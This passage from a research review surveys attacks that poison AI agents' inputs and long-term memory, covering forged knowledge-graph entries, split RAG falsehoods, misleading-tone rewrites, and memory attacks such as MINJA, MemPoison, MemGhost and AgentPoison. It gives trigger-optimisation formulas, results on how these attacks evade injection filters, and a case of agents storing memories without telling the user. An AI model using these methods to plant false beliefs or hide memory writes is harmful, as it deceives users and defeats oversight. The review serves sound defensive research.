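The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, released between 2024 and early 2026. In 30 trials per model, they asked directly whether the program was protected against SQL injection. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in the other 269. The researchers counted six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 answers as acceptance even though they included caveats. If those six don't count as acceptance, its rate is 80%.

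They then varied the conditions for three of the models:

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | GPT-5-mini (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no question, competent forgery | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same forgery, open-ended question | 3% | 7% | 55% |
| Yes/no question, forgery with minor flaws | 32% | 30% | 15% |
| Yes/no question, forgery with a suspicious name | 0% | 0% | 0% |
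| Yes/no question, second tool contradicts the graph | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The results depended heavily on how the question was phrased. When the researchers asked for a general analysis of the function's security, the models mostly hedged and did not give a verdict, though they may have done so without noticing the forgery. The 100% figure therefore applies to an agent that has to answer yes or no, as it might if its answer decides whether code goes live.

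The graph only described functions and links, so the models had to infer that the program was safe. The invented function's name made that conclusion nearly obvious. In a second scenario, which required even less inference, the researchers added a fake package with a very high version number, and the models accepted it as the latest version in all 270 trials.

The cases where the models resisted give better evidence of their reasoning. In one scenario, the corrupted graph presented insecure code as the organisation's standard pattern. Three models, tested ten times each, accepted it in only 0–20% of trials because they identified the code as bad practice. They were evidently comparing the graph with what they had learned in training. They had no such training to draw on when a claim was about one organisation's private software.

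One model's response also depended on how the data arrived. GPT-5.1 rejected the forgery every time the researchers pasted the data into the conversation as text, and accepted it every time the data came from the query tool. Since the data was the same, the model seems to have given more weight to a tool's output than to a user's text.

### What can the agent check?

A general reminder to be sceptical did not help models tell poisoned data from clean data. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues asked three models to review their first answers and consider whether the data might be unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rejected both poisoned and clean data every time. The other two models also rejected clean and poisoned data at equal rates. We should expect this, because a competent forgery looks the same as a genuine entry to a model that sees only the graph.

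The last row of the table shows the effect of evidence from outside the graph. The second tool searched the source code and reported that the cleaning function didn't exist. Most of the models' answers then pointed out the contradiction or rejected the claim in the graph, although the test was small, with at most ten valid trials per model. Weaker evidence had less effect in an earlier trial, where the agent could also search records of the developers' work. The records didn't mention the new function, but the agent reasoned that developers don't record every change there and kept its conclusion. That argument was sensible and would have been right if the function had been genuine. The researchers also propose signed records of origin for graph data but did not test them.

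In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) looked more closely at how an agent's beliefs depend on what it can check. They studied security agents, which look for weaknesses in computer systems. These agents consulted a store of 8,651 write-ups by people who had attacked similar systems. They wrote false write-ups for 11 hacking challenges and 11 real vulnerabilities. A typical one claimed that some component had a built-in protection that made the real attack useless.

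An agent counted as having adopted the false claim if its strategy depended on something found only in the false write-up. This test is stricter than looking for a phrase in the output, because the agent has to act on the claim. Some agents dismissed a real vulnerability, some pursued one that didn't exist, and others attacked the right one in the wrong way.

Park and colleagues sort claims by what the agent could use to refute them:

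| Evidence that could refute the claim | Their name for the claim | What the agents did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code or settings the agent can inspect | Code-verifiable | Almost always rejected it |
| Facts the model learned in training | Knowledge-verifiable | Depended on the model |
| Neither | Runtime-dependent | Almost always adopted it |

Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, adopted seven of the 11 false claims about real vulnerabilities. All seven concerned vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ended. It rejected the three claims about famous older vulnerabilities, such as the Log4Shell flaw from 2021, and one about a newer vulnerability in the database software Redis. An earlier model had adopted the Redis claim, but Opus 4.6 had enough knowledge of how Redis works to reject it.

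In hacking challenges where no correct write-up competed with the false one, Claude adopted the false claim in all five it was tested on, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro (2025) did so in all nine.

The three categories fit the results very well, partly because Park and colleagues considered whether the agents had adopted the claims when assigning the real vulnerabilities to categories. One challenge provides more independent evidence. When the researchers compared the three model families, all of them adopted a false claim about a database. In a full run with tools, however, the agent rejected the claim after finding local code that contradicted it.

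The rejections are also better evidence about reasoning than the adoptions. A false write-up often included a complete alternative plan, and an agent that followed it may simply have copied it. To reject the plan, an agent had to compare the claim with something else. But none of the agents looked for new evidence by checking which version of a component was installed or by running a test.

### Does it help to compare sources?

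Park and colleagues also had the agent retrieve several write-ups and compare them. They report that it adopted substantially fewer false claims when correct write-ups were available, but they give no figure. The comparison failed when there was no correct write-up, and voting across sources would have the same problem. Correct write-ups are likely to be missing in the first days after someone discloses a vulnerability, when few people have written about it and agents most need outside information. An attacker could also publish several false write-ups that agree with each other, although the researchers did not test this.

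They do give figures for instructing the agent to separate the claims it could verify from those it couldn't, and not to treat the second group as established. On five challenges, this reduced adoption from 100% to zero or close to it. The result seems to conflict with Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' finding that system instructions to verify tool results had no effect. The results probably differ because the security agents could consult the challenge's source code, while the agents with the corrupted graph had only the graph.

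### Two passages that mislead only together

A filter may find a false premise that is contained in a single passage. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the falsehood between two passages so that neither alone gives a wrong answer to the user's question.

Their example is a question about which country won the 2018 football World Cup. The true answer is France, and the attacker wants the model to answer Argentina. The attack goes as follows:

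1. The attacker picks a similar event to stand in for the World Cup, in this case the 2016 Olympic Games.
2. The first planted passage claims that Argentina won the Olympic event. It does not mention the World Cup.
3. The second planted passage claims that the same team won both events. It does not name the team.
4. The retriever returns both passages, and the model combines them.

If w(x) stands for the winner of event x, the model reasons that

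w(Olympics) = Argentina and w(World Cup) = w(Olympics), so w(World Cup) = Argentina.

The logic is valid, but both premises are false.

| Passages in the model's context | What they imply about the 2018 World Cup |
| --- | --- |
| First planted passage only | Nothing |
| Second planted passage only | The winner also won the Olympic event, but no team is named |
| Both planted passages | Argentina won |
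| Both planted passages and a genuine report | A contradiction between Argentina and France |

A good fact-checker could still catch these passages, since Argentina did not win the Olympic event either. Zhang and colleagues make this harder in other examples by inventing the stand-in. In one, the question is about the number of episodes in a television series, and the poisoned passage describes a series that doesn't exist, so no genuine passage is likely to contradict it.

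In practice, the context usually contains genuine passages too, as in the last row of the table. The researchers planted two passages per question and retrieved ten, so at least eight were genuine. They added a short suffix to each planted passage to give it more influence. One suffix is a claim that the passage is authoritative, and the other is a claim that the two subjects are interchangeable.

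The attacker chose the suffixes in two stages. First, software searched for the pair of suffixes that worked best across a sample of questions, using 4,000 calls to the target system. Then, for each question where that pair failed, the attacker tried similar suffixes until one worked, making at most 25 attempts. The results below show how often Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model from 2025, gave the attacker's answer.

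| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-part falsehood, no suffixes | 42% | 66% | 40% |
| With randomly chosen suffixes | 50% | 73% | 41% |
| With the best general pair of suffixes | 50% | 65% | 22% |
| With suffixes tuned to each question | 88% | 90% | 83% |
| Zou and colleagues' attack, two passages | 32% | 76% | 51% |

The paper's headline success rate of over 80% therefore depends on trial and error with each question. Without suffixes, the two-part falsehood did better than Zou and colleagues' direct approach on one collection and worse on the other two. The compute-intensive search for a general pair of suffixes had no visible benefit here, since randomly chosen suffixes did as well or better.

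The two-part design had a clearer advantage against filters. For example, one filter removes passages that attract an unusual share of the model's attention. With it in place, Zhang and colleagues' tuned attack succeeded 72% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 17% for Zou and colleagues' attack.

Whether the model combined the two passages is less certain. The published samples all open with the user's question, and a few lines later the first passage states the attacker's answer, though about a different subject. A model could copy that answer without using the second passage. A test with only the first passage would settle this, but Zhang and colleagues, who varied the number of copies of each passage, always included at least one of each.

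They also tested a defence in which the model answers from each passage separately and the majority answer is used. It reduced the attack's success, which fits the idea that the model needs both passages at once. But eight genuine answers would also outvote two copied ones, so this result doesn't rule out copying either.

The researchers suggest that stronger reasoning makes a model more vulnerable because it helps the model connect the passages. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 88% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% against Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, another old model with modest reasoning ability, was almost as vulnerable (80%) as Grok 4 Fast (84%), a reasoning model from 2025. The suffixes are also partly instructions, so newer models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better.

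### Accurate facts in a misleading tone

Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer*, tried to mislead agents without planting a false answer. They had a language model rewrite a genuine document in one of two styles, keeping its names, dates and places unchanged. The hesitant style presents the evidence as patchy and in need of more checking, while the overconfident style presents everything as settled.

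If a poisoned passage doesn't contain the attacker's answer, the agent can't copy that answer from it, so any effect must come from a change in how the agent works, such as how often it searches or when it stops.

The researchers supplied five documents per question and rewrote one of them. Besides ReAct, they tested Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent criticises its own progress, and Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning and scores them. They tested the hesitant style with GPT-4.1 (2025) on HotpotQA, and the overconfident style with Qwen3-32B (2025) on FEVER, a collection of claims that the agent has to verify.

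| Agent | Hesitant style: tokens used by GPT-4.1 | Hesitant style: correct answers | Overconfident style: correct answers from Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | 2,100 → 4,300 | 84% → 83% | 72% → 55% |
| Reflexion | 4,500 → 13,100 | 87% → 85% | 75% → 58% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 15,200 → 32,400 | 89% → 88% | 78% → 62% |

The hesitant document made the agents do unnecessary work but hardly affected their answers. Reflexion did the most extra work, probably because its self-criticism step gives it another chance to question its reasoning. With the overconfident document, the agents used 6–11% fewer tokens and made many more mistakes. Each style was tested with a different model and task, so we can't tell whether the overconfident document would also have caused GPT-4.1 to make more mistakes.

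These results need replication. Zhou and Wang do not give the number of questions they tested, and a note in their appendix refers to experiments that are not yet final. In their abstract they mention a 4.4-fold increase in reasoning steps, but the largest increase in the results is the near-tripling of Reflexion's tokens.

They explain the effect as mimicry: an agent that reads hesitant text starts to reason hesitantly. To measure this, they analysed only the agent's own thoughts and searches, and left out the retrieved text. One of their measures is

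confidence = certain words / (certain words + hedging words)

Another score compares each new search query with the average of the earlier ones, and a high value means the agent keeps searching for the same thing. In the paper's example, confidence fell sharply and repeated searching rose soon after the agent read the hesitantly worded document. But the example is a single run, and its reported confidence score fell below zero, which is impossible under the paper's formula.

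The same measures can be used to detect poisoned runs. Zhou and Wang built a monitor that caught 95% of poisoned runs and flagged 6.2% of clean ones. A simple limit on the number of steps flagged 42% of clean runs when set to catch as many poisoned ones, because hard questions also take many steps.

Mimicry may not be needed to explain the extra searching. In the researchers' example, the hesitant version of a film director's biography keeps his date of birth but adds that the original records are incomplete and that recent doubts call for cross-checking. These are new claims about the evidence that the original biography doesn't support. An agent that believes them has a good reason to look up the date again, so the extra searching may be another case of sound reasoning from a false premise.

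## How does false material enter an agent's long-term memory and stay there?

Once an agent has copied a false claim from a planted passage into its long-term memory, deleting the passage won't end the claim's effect. The attacker therefore only needs the agent to read the passage once.

Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, describe the cycle for an agent that learns from its past tasks. When a request q arrives, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks from its memory M and uses them as worked examples. It then works out a solution R_q. If the task seems to have gone well, the agent adds a record of it to the memory:

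M ← M ∪ {(q, R_q)}

The next similar request can retrieve the new record, and the cycle continues. The record holds the request and the solution, but not the older memories that led to the solution.

The delivery robot shows why this matters:

1. On Monday, the robot reads the false notice that sends it round by the loading dock, and saves this as a memory.
2. On Tuesday, a caretaker takes the notice down.
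3. On Wednesday, the robot has a parcel for the fourth floor. It retrieves Monday's memory, goes by the loading dock and delivers the parcel safely. It saves the trip as a success.
4. On Thursday, someone finds Monday's memory and deletes it.
5. On Friday, the robot retrieves Wednesday's record and goes by the loading dock again.

Wednesday's record is accurate because the robot did deliver a parcel that way, so a fact-checker would have no reason to remove it. To undo the attack, someone would have to know that the trip depended on Monday's memory, and agents don't usually track such dependencies.

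An ordinary email can plant false material in an agent's memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives the example of a message claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves the new address. When the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker, even if the user deleted the original email long ago. In tests on five agents, the planted material got into memory about 98% of the time, and on average about 60% of the attacks later took effect. The attacker could not see the memory or the user's requests, so each email was worded to resemble requests an office worker might make.

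### Four ways to write a memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four channels through which agents write memories:

- Explicit instruction: something the agent reads tells it to remember a statement, and it does.
- Standing policy: the developer has told the agent to save anything relevant or important, and the model judges what qualifies.
- Compaction: when the context fills up or a session ends, the model condenses what happened into a summary and saves it.
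- Skill creation: the agent turns a task it has completed into a procedure it can reuse.

Only the explicit channel requires the attacker to give the agent an instruction. To exploit a standing policy, the attacker only has to write something that looks worth saving. To exploit compaction, the attacker can make a document long enough to fill the context, so that the agent writes its summary while the document is still there.

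A poisoned skill can become more entrenched with use. Some agents revise their skills after each task and treat every step that ran without an error as validated. If the attacker's step raises no error, later revisions build on it.

The study sorts attacks on these channels into six classes:

| Attack class | Channel | What the attacker's material does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit command insertion | Explicit instruction | Tells the agent to save something |
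| Conditional command insertion | Explicit instruction | Tells the agent to save something once the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | Compaction | Repeats a claim so that it seems important enough for the summary |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | Standing policy | States a false fact that looks worth keeping |
| False precedent insertion | Standing policy | Describes a past success that never happened |
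| Skill-procedure insertion | Skill creation | Leads the agent through a task with a harmful step in it |

### Storage is only half of the attack

The researchers built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 attacks of these six kinds. They ran it on OpenClaw and Hermes, two personal agents, both using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025). In each test, the agent encountered the attacker's material during a task, and the researchers checked whether it had saved the false claim or instruction. They then opened a new session, made a related request and checked whether the agent's response followed the planted memory.

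They calculated the second rate only for attacks that had passed the first check, so multiplying the two gives the success rate of the whole attack:

| Attack class | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: followed if saved | OpenClaw: whole attack | Hermes: saved | Hermes: followed if saved | Hermes: whole attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit command | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
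| Conditional command | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Compaction | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| False fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| False precedent | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% | 36% |

On average, the whole attack succeeded about 5% of the time on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Hermes saves material more freely and loads its saved memories into every new session. According to the researchers, OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model starts a search, so many planted memories were never used.

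Storage rates alone can be a misleading measure of an attack's success. OpenClaw saved conditional commands almost four times as often as explicit ones but followed them much less often, so the two attacks were about equally successful.

The researchers conclude that an agent is easier to poison the more freely it writes and retrieves memories. This is plausible, but they compared only two agents, so they can't separate the effect of memory from the agents' other differences. The results may also understate how easily agents are poisoned. In the email, Slack and web tests, the researchers labelled the attacker's text as external and warned the agent not to trust it, a warning that a deployed agent may not get.

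### Why injection filters miss much of it

A filter against prompt injection might catch false material, since the material arrives in the text an agent reads. The researchers tested four such filters. The middle columns separate attacks with a recognisable pattern (commands and heavy repetition) from attacks that look like ordinary content (false facts, precedents and skills).

| Filter | Caught: recognisable pattern | Caught: ordinary-looking | False alarms on harmless text |
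| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |

These filters look for instructions to the model. A false statement about office policy contains no instructions, and the agent saves it for the same reason it saves a true one. Even PromptArmor, which inspects the text with a 70-billion-parameter language model, missed more than half of the ordinary-looking attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than poisoned text.

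Retraining detectors on examples of memory poisoning gave mixed results. PIGuard's detection rate for ordinary-looking attacks rose from 18% to 47%, but its detection rate for other attacks fell slightly and its false alarm rate rose to 5%. The researchers say that retraining brought no meaningful improvement. That seems too harsh for CommandSans, whose overall detection rate rose from 52% to 61% while its false alarm rate fell from 45% to 9%.

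### Three attacks and the access they need

Three attacks show that the way false material enters an agent's memory depends on the attacker's access and on how that memory works. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, which works through ordinary conversation. Srivastava and He's MemoryGraft plants false records of past successes. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) targets memory systems that save only selected information and rewrite it first.

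| | MINJA | MemoryGraft | MemPoison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the attacker needs | A user account on an agent whose users share one memory | A document the agent reads, and an agent that runs code from documents | A conversation with the agent or a document it reads, and a trigger in the later request |
| Agents in the main test | Medical-records, shopping and question-answering agents with GPT-4 (2023) or GPT-4o (2024) | A data-analysis agent with GPT-4o | Personal, medical and financial agents with GPT-4o-mini (2024) |
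| Contents of the memory | Records from up to 50 ordinary requests and 10–15 attack requests, plus a few starting examples | 100 ordinary records, 10 poisoned | 2,000 ordinary memories, 1 poisoned |
| Main result | Attacker's reasoning in 77% of responses to targeted requests | Poisoned records made up 48% of those retrieved | Agent followed the poison in 77–95% of triggered requests |

The percentages in the last row aren't comparable, because the MemoryGraft figure measures only retrieval.

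### MINJA: teaching the agent a bad habit

The MINJA attacker wants the agent to swap one thing for another, such as looking up patient B when a clinician asks about patient A.

The attacker can't write to the memory directly, so the agent has to produce the poisoned records itself. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds reasoning that redirects the agent to patient B. The agent's answer repeats this reasoning, and the exchange goes into memory. The attacker then keeps repeating the question, each time with a little less of the added text. The agent can now retrieve its own earlier answers as examples, so it keeps switching to patient B. By the end, the stored question looks like any other question about patient A, which makes it easy to retrieve when a real clinician asks one.

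Dong and colleagues report that 98.2% of the attack queries produced the malicious reasoning they were meant to store. Later success rates ranged from 57% for swapped patients to 99% for swapped products in a GPT-4o shopping agent. These rates already include any failures at the storage stage, so multiplying them by 98.2% would count those failures twice.

The agents' memories held few records at the start, which helped the attacker. When the researchers raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, the success rate of attacks that swapped patients fell from 69% to 31%. The rates for swapped medications and products stayed above 80%. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that deployed systems accumulate many legitimate queries, so tests with few ordinary records may overstate the danger for some tasks.

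An attack that relies on shared memory won't work on every agent, since a personal assistant may keep each user's memories separate. But workplace agents are starting to share memory between users. Wang and colleagues cite Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent for Slack that serves everyone in a channel and builds up knowledge of the channel over time. Any member, or anyone who takes over a member's account, could influence what the agent tells the others.

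### MemoryGraft: false experience

MemoryGraft exploits an agent's tendency to repeat what worked before, without needing a trigger or a false fact. It plants records that describe unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a check on the data, and label them as safe and validated.

Srivastava and He tested DataInterpreter, an agent from the MetaGPT framework that analyses data by writing and running code. It searches its memory both by keywords and by embeddings, then combines the top three records from each search. A poisoned record therefore only has to reach the top three in one search to be retrieved. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, 23 of them poisoned. A random draw of 48 records from the same memory would have included about four poisoned ones.

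This is good evidence that a few well-worded records can crowd out many others, but weaker evidence about how such records get into an agent's memory. The agent ran code in the attacker's document, and that code built the whole store, including the 100 harmless records, so the agent never decided that the false experiences were worth saving. An attacker who can get an agent to run their code also has more direct ways to do damage.

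Srivastava and He also conclude that the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts, but they don't report how often it did so. An agent might retrieve a bad example and still do the task properly.

### MemPoison: surviving the edit

Many newer memory systems use a language model to pick out important facts from conversations, reword them and store each one separately. This can break an attack that relies on a trigger, because the system may discard the trigger as noise, store it separately from the false claim or change its wording.

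Wang and colleagues write a sentence in which the trigger and the false claim depend on each other, so that the memory system is likely to keep them together. They also choose a trigger that resembles the name of a person, place or organisation, because language models tend to keep names unchanged when they reword a text.

Finally, they adjust the trigger so that requests containing it will retrieve the planted memory. They join it to a batch of B sample texts and minimise

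L_conc = (1/B) Σ ‖E(T(τ, s_i)) − μ‖²

where T(τ, s_i) is the sentence that joins trigger τ to sample text s_i, E gives its embedding, and μ is the average of the embeddings in the batch. A low value means that any text with the trigger has much the same embedding, whatever else it says. A triggered request then lies close to the planted memory. A second term keeps this cluster away from ordinary memories:

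L_iso = (1/BN) Σ Σ max(0, δ − ‖E(T(τ, s_i)) − c_n‖)

Here c_1 to c_N are the centres of groups of ordinary texts. The penalty applies whenever a text with the trigger comes within distance δ of one of them. As a result, a request without the trigger is unlikely to retrieve the poison.

The researchers tested the selective memory systems A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0. When they removed the joining sentence in the Mem0 tests, the system still saved the trigger and the claim about half the time, but the attack never succeeded.

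The planted memory also lasted. After 40 rounds of ordinary conversation, the attack still succeeded 90–95% of the time, whether the system was merging old memories, updating them or forgetting them. Merging did more harm to the genuine memories. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 93% after 10 rounds to 81% after 40.

The attacker still has to get the trigger into a later request. Wang and colleagues suggest hiding it in a page the user will ask the agent to summarise, or choosing trigger words the user is likely to type. Their success rates apply only when the trigger is present.

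### How three moderate obstacles add up

Wang and colleagues also ran MINJA against these memory systems. With A-Mem and the medical agent, the system saved the poison in 44% of attempts. The poisoned memory was the top search result for 23% of the test requests, and the agent followed it for 11%. Dividing each figure by the one before gives the approximate chance of passing each step:

| Step | MINJA | MemPoison |
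| --- | --- | --- |
| The system saves the poison | 44% | 98% |
| The search ranks it first, if saved | 52% | 96% |
| The agent follows it, if ranked first | 48% | 96% |
| Whole attack | 11% | 90% |

For MINJA, multiplying the chances of success at the three steps gives an overall chance of 0.44 × 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.11. An attacker who perfected any one step would still succeed only 21–25% of the time. A defender can halve the overall chance by halving the chance at any one step.

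The comparison puts MINJA at a disadvantage, however, because Wang and colleagues planted one poisoned memory by default, whereas MINJA is designed to build up many. Even with a simple store that saved everything, MINJA succeeded only 6–45% of the time.

### Does a newer model refuse to save the poison?

In Wang and colleagues' main test, the memory system decided what to save and the agent's model only used the results. Newer models in that role resisted attack little better than GPT-4o-mini. The attack on the personal agent succeeded 85% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 88% with Claude Opus 4.6, both 2026 models.

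The researchers then attacked Hermes, where the agent's model also decides what to save. Claude Opus 4.6 saved the poison in 20% of cases, and the attack succeeded in 12%. GPT-5.4 saved it in 83%, and the attack succeeded in 71%. Three other models, including Kimi K2.5, saved and followed it every time. Claude evidently resisted the attack much better when it decided what to save than when it read a memory that something else had saved.

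Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved very few of the memories that Pulipaka and colleagues tried to plant, but a stronger attack can succeed against the same model. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) succeeded in 71.4% of 56 test cases against an agent running Sonnet 4.6, and in 87.5% against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. Their attacker can send only one email and never sees how the agent responds. An attack counts as a success only if the agent saves the false memory, gives the user no sign of it and acts on it in a later session.

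The attack, called MemGhost, uses a language model that the researchers trained to write these emails. They practised on an imitation agent and scored each email by

R = R_inj · (R_stl + λ)

R_inj measures how successfully the email planted the false memory, and R_stl measures how little the agent's reply revealed about it. The small constant λ lets the model learn from an email that planted a memory but was noticed. R_inj is five times as high when the memory goes into a file the agent loads for every task as when it goes into one the agent has to search.

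This preference may help explain why MemGhost did so much better against OpenClaw than the attacks in MPBench. OpenClaw searches some of its memory only on demand, but according to Zhang and colleagues it loads certain core files every time, so a false memory in one of those files doesn't have to be retrieved. The two studies also used different models, so the choice of file probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

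The researchers selected test cases that favoured the attack. They wrote 200 candidate memories, placed them directly into OpenClaw's memory, and drew the 56 test cases from the 108 that changed its behaviour as intended. An attacker with an arbitrary false memory in mind would probably succeed less often.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Security organisations now treat memory poisoning as a distinct risk. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, included "Memory & Context Poisoning" (ASI06) in its first Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which drew on more than 100 experts. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), the entry's co-lead says the core problem is that an agent carries untrusted input forward instead of just processing it. MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI has a similar entry, *AI Agent Context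 Poisoning*, which distinguishes poison in a lasting memory from poison in a single conversation. Neither category shows how often such attacks happen.

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) provides good evidence that companies have tried a mild form of the attack. Security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, intended to plant something in an assistant's memory. The companies had hidden the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, telling it to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

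All 31 were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sold security products. Free tools make it easy to add such a button to a website.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked or how many memories changed. The results varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported behaviours no longer worked in Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who signs a costly contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

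These prompts reach the assistant as if the user had typed them. MPBench excludes attackers who can send messages as the user, so its results don't cover the method these companies used. A filter that inspects only outside documents would also miss these prompts.

The more alarming cases are demonstrations by researchers. Cisco's researchers found a weakness in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and named it MemoryTrap. A developer downloads a software project and approves the agent's suggestion to install the project's required packages. Malicious code in the project then alters the agent's memory and the settings for scripts that run automatically. These changes affect the developer's other projects and persist after a restart. The security researcher Johann Rehberger and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 demonstrated the cases involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, although *From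 Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* lists them as real-world incidents.

After Cisco reported MemoryTrap, Anthropic stopped including users' memories in Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions that the model gives the highest priority. OWASP says the change reduced the risk from the specific route that Cisco found. The change gives a poisoned memory less authority, but a false entry already on a developer's computer would stay there until someone deleted it.

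## Can a poisoned memory make a vehicle or household robot act dangerously?

Some driving agents keep a long-term memory of traffic situations and what the driver did in each one. In a new situation, the agent retrieves the most similar records and uses them as examples, so a poisoned record could make it brake or accelerate at the wrong moment. Researchers have produced dangerous decisions this way in simulation, and a related attack made a real test vehicle drive into cardboard boxes. In all of these attacks, however, the attacker controlled something besides the memory.

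Three studies from 2024 started this line of work. Later researchers have rerun one of them, AgentPoison, to count collisions and try newer models.

### Finding a phrase that retrieves the poison

In AgentPoison, Chen and colleagues put the trigger phrase in both the planted records and the query. The attacker needs a phrase that moves very different queries to the same part of the embedding space, where only the planted records lie.

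Two losses measure how well a phrase does this. The attacker's software adds the phrase to each query q_j in a sample Q and embeds the results. It also sorts the embeddings of ordinary queries into N clusters with centres c_1 to c_N. The uniqueness loss is

L_uni(x) = −(1 / (N · |Q|)) Σ_n Σ_j ‖E(q_j ⊕ x) − c_n‖

This is the average distance from the triggered queries to the ordinary clusters, with a minus sign, so a lower loss means a greater distance. The compactness loss measures how widely the triggered queries are spread, much like L_conc in MemPoison:

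L_cpt(x) = (1 / |Q|) Σ_j ‖E(q_j ⊕ x) − Ē(x)‖

where Ē(x) is the average embedding of the triggered queries. The software minimises L_uni + λ · L_cpt, where λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose the ordinary clusters have centres at (5, 0) and (15, 0), and the attacker tries three phrases on two queries, with λ = 1:

| Phrase | Where the two queries land | L_uni | L_cpt | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
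| A | (10, 12) and (10, −12) | −13 | 12 | −1 |
| B | Both at (10, 0) | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| C | Both at (10, 12) | −13 | 0 | −13 |

Phrase A moves the queries away from the ordinary clusters but in opposite directions, so a record planted near one query would not be retrieved for the other. Phrase B keeps the queries together but so close to the ordinary clusters that genuine records might outrank the planted ones. Phrase C suits the attacker because it keeps the queries together and moves them well away from the ordinary clusters.

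A phrase could score well on both losses and still fail, because the model might ignore the planted records or because the phrase might be obvious gibberish. Chen and colleagues therefore add two constraints. The target loss is the average probability that the model chooses the attacker's action, with a minus sign. The coherence loss is

L_coh(x) = −(1/T) Σ_i log p(token i | earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens in the triggered query and p comes from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The loss is high when GPT-2 finds the text surprising. Both losses have to stay below a set limit.

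The search for the phrase works in rounds:

1. A language model suggests several starting phrases that suit the agent's task.
2. The software picks one position in each phrase and uses the gradient of the first two losses to shortlist 500 replacement tokens. The gradient predicts how a small change in the embedding would change the loss.
3. It samples 100 of these, favouring tokens that read naturally, and drops any that miss the limit on the target loss without improving on the previous round.
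4. It keeps the best phrases and repeats the process.

Both embedding losses improved retrieval in the driving test. Successful retrieval fell from 80.0% to 57.4% without the uniqueness loss and to 63.0% without the compactness loss. Removing the coherence constraint raised retrieval slightly, to 83.5%, but made the triggered queries look much less natural.

### From retrieval to a sudden stop

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on Agent-Driver, an agent that plans a vehicle's path using about 23,000 stored driving experiences. They added 20 poisoned records, each containing a six-token phrase, and tried to make the vehicle stop suddenly.

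The planted records were real experiences in which stopping had been the right decision. The researchers only added the phrase, so that the agent would associate it with stopping. Someone who checked each record's action against its situation would find no mistake.

They counted a retrieval as successful only if every retrieved record was poisoned. This strict rule suits Agent-Driver because its language model picks the most relevant of the retrieved records and might pick a genuine one if any were retrieved. They then measured how often the agent chose a sudden stop after a successful retrieval, and how often the final outcome occurred across all 250 test cases.

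The measured outcome was a planned path for the next three seconds that strayed too far from the reference path, not a crash. The table covers two language models, GPT-3.5 (2022) and a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B (2024), and two kinds of retriever. A contrastive retriever learns by pulling matching texts together and pushing others apart, while an end-to-end retriever trains together with the model that uses its results.

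| Model and retriever | Retrieval succeeded | Sudden stop, if retrieved | Both | Path strayed too far | Normal accuracy: poisoned (clean) memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, contrastive | 80.0% | 68.5% | 54.8% | 56.8% | 91.1% (91.6%) |
| GPT-3.5, end-to-end | 84.4% | 64.9% | 54.8% | 59.6% | 92.0% (92.7%) |
| Llama 3, contrastive | 78.0% | 94.7% | 73.9% | 54.7% | 84.0% (83.6%) |
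| Llama 3, end-to-end | 82.4% | 93.2% | 76.8% | 58.9% | 82.4% (83.0%) |

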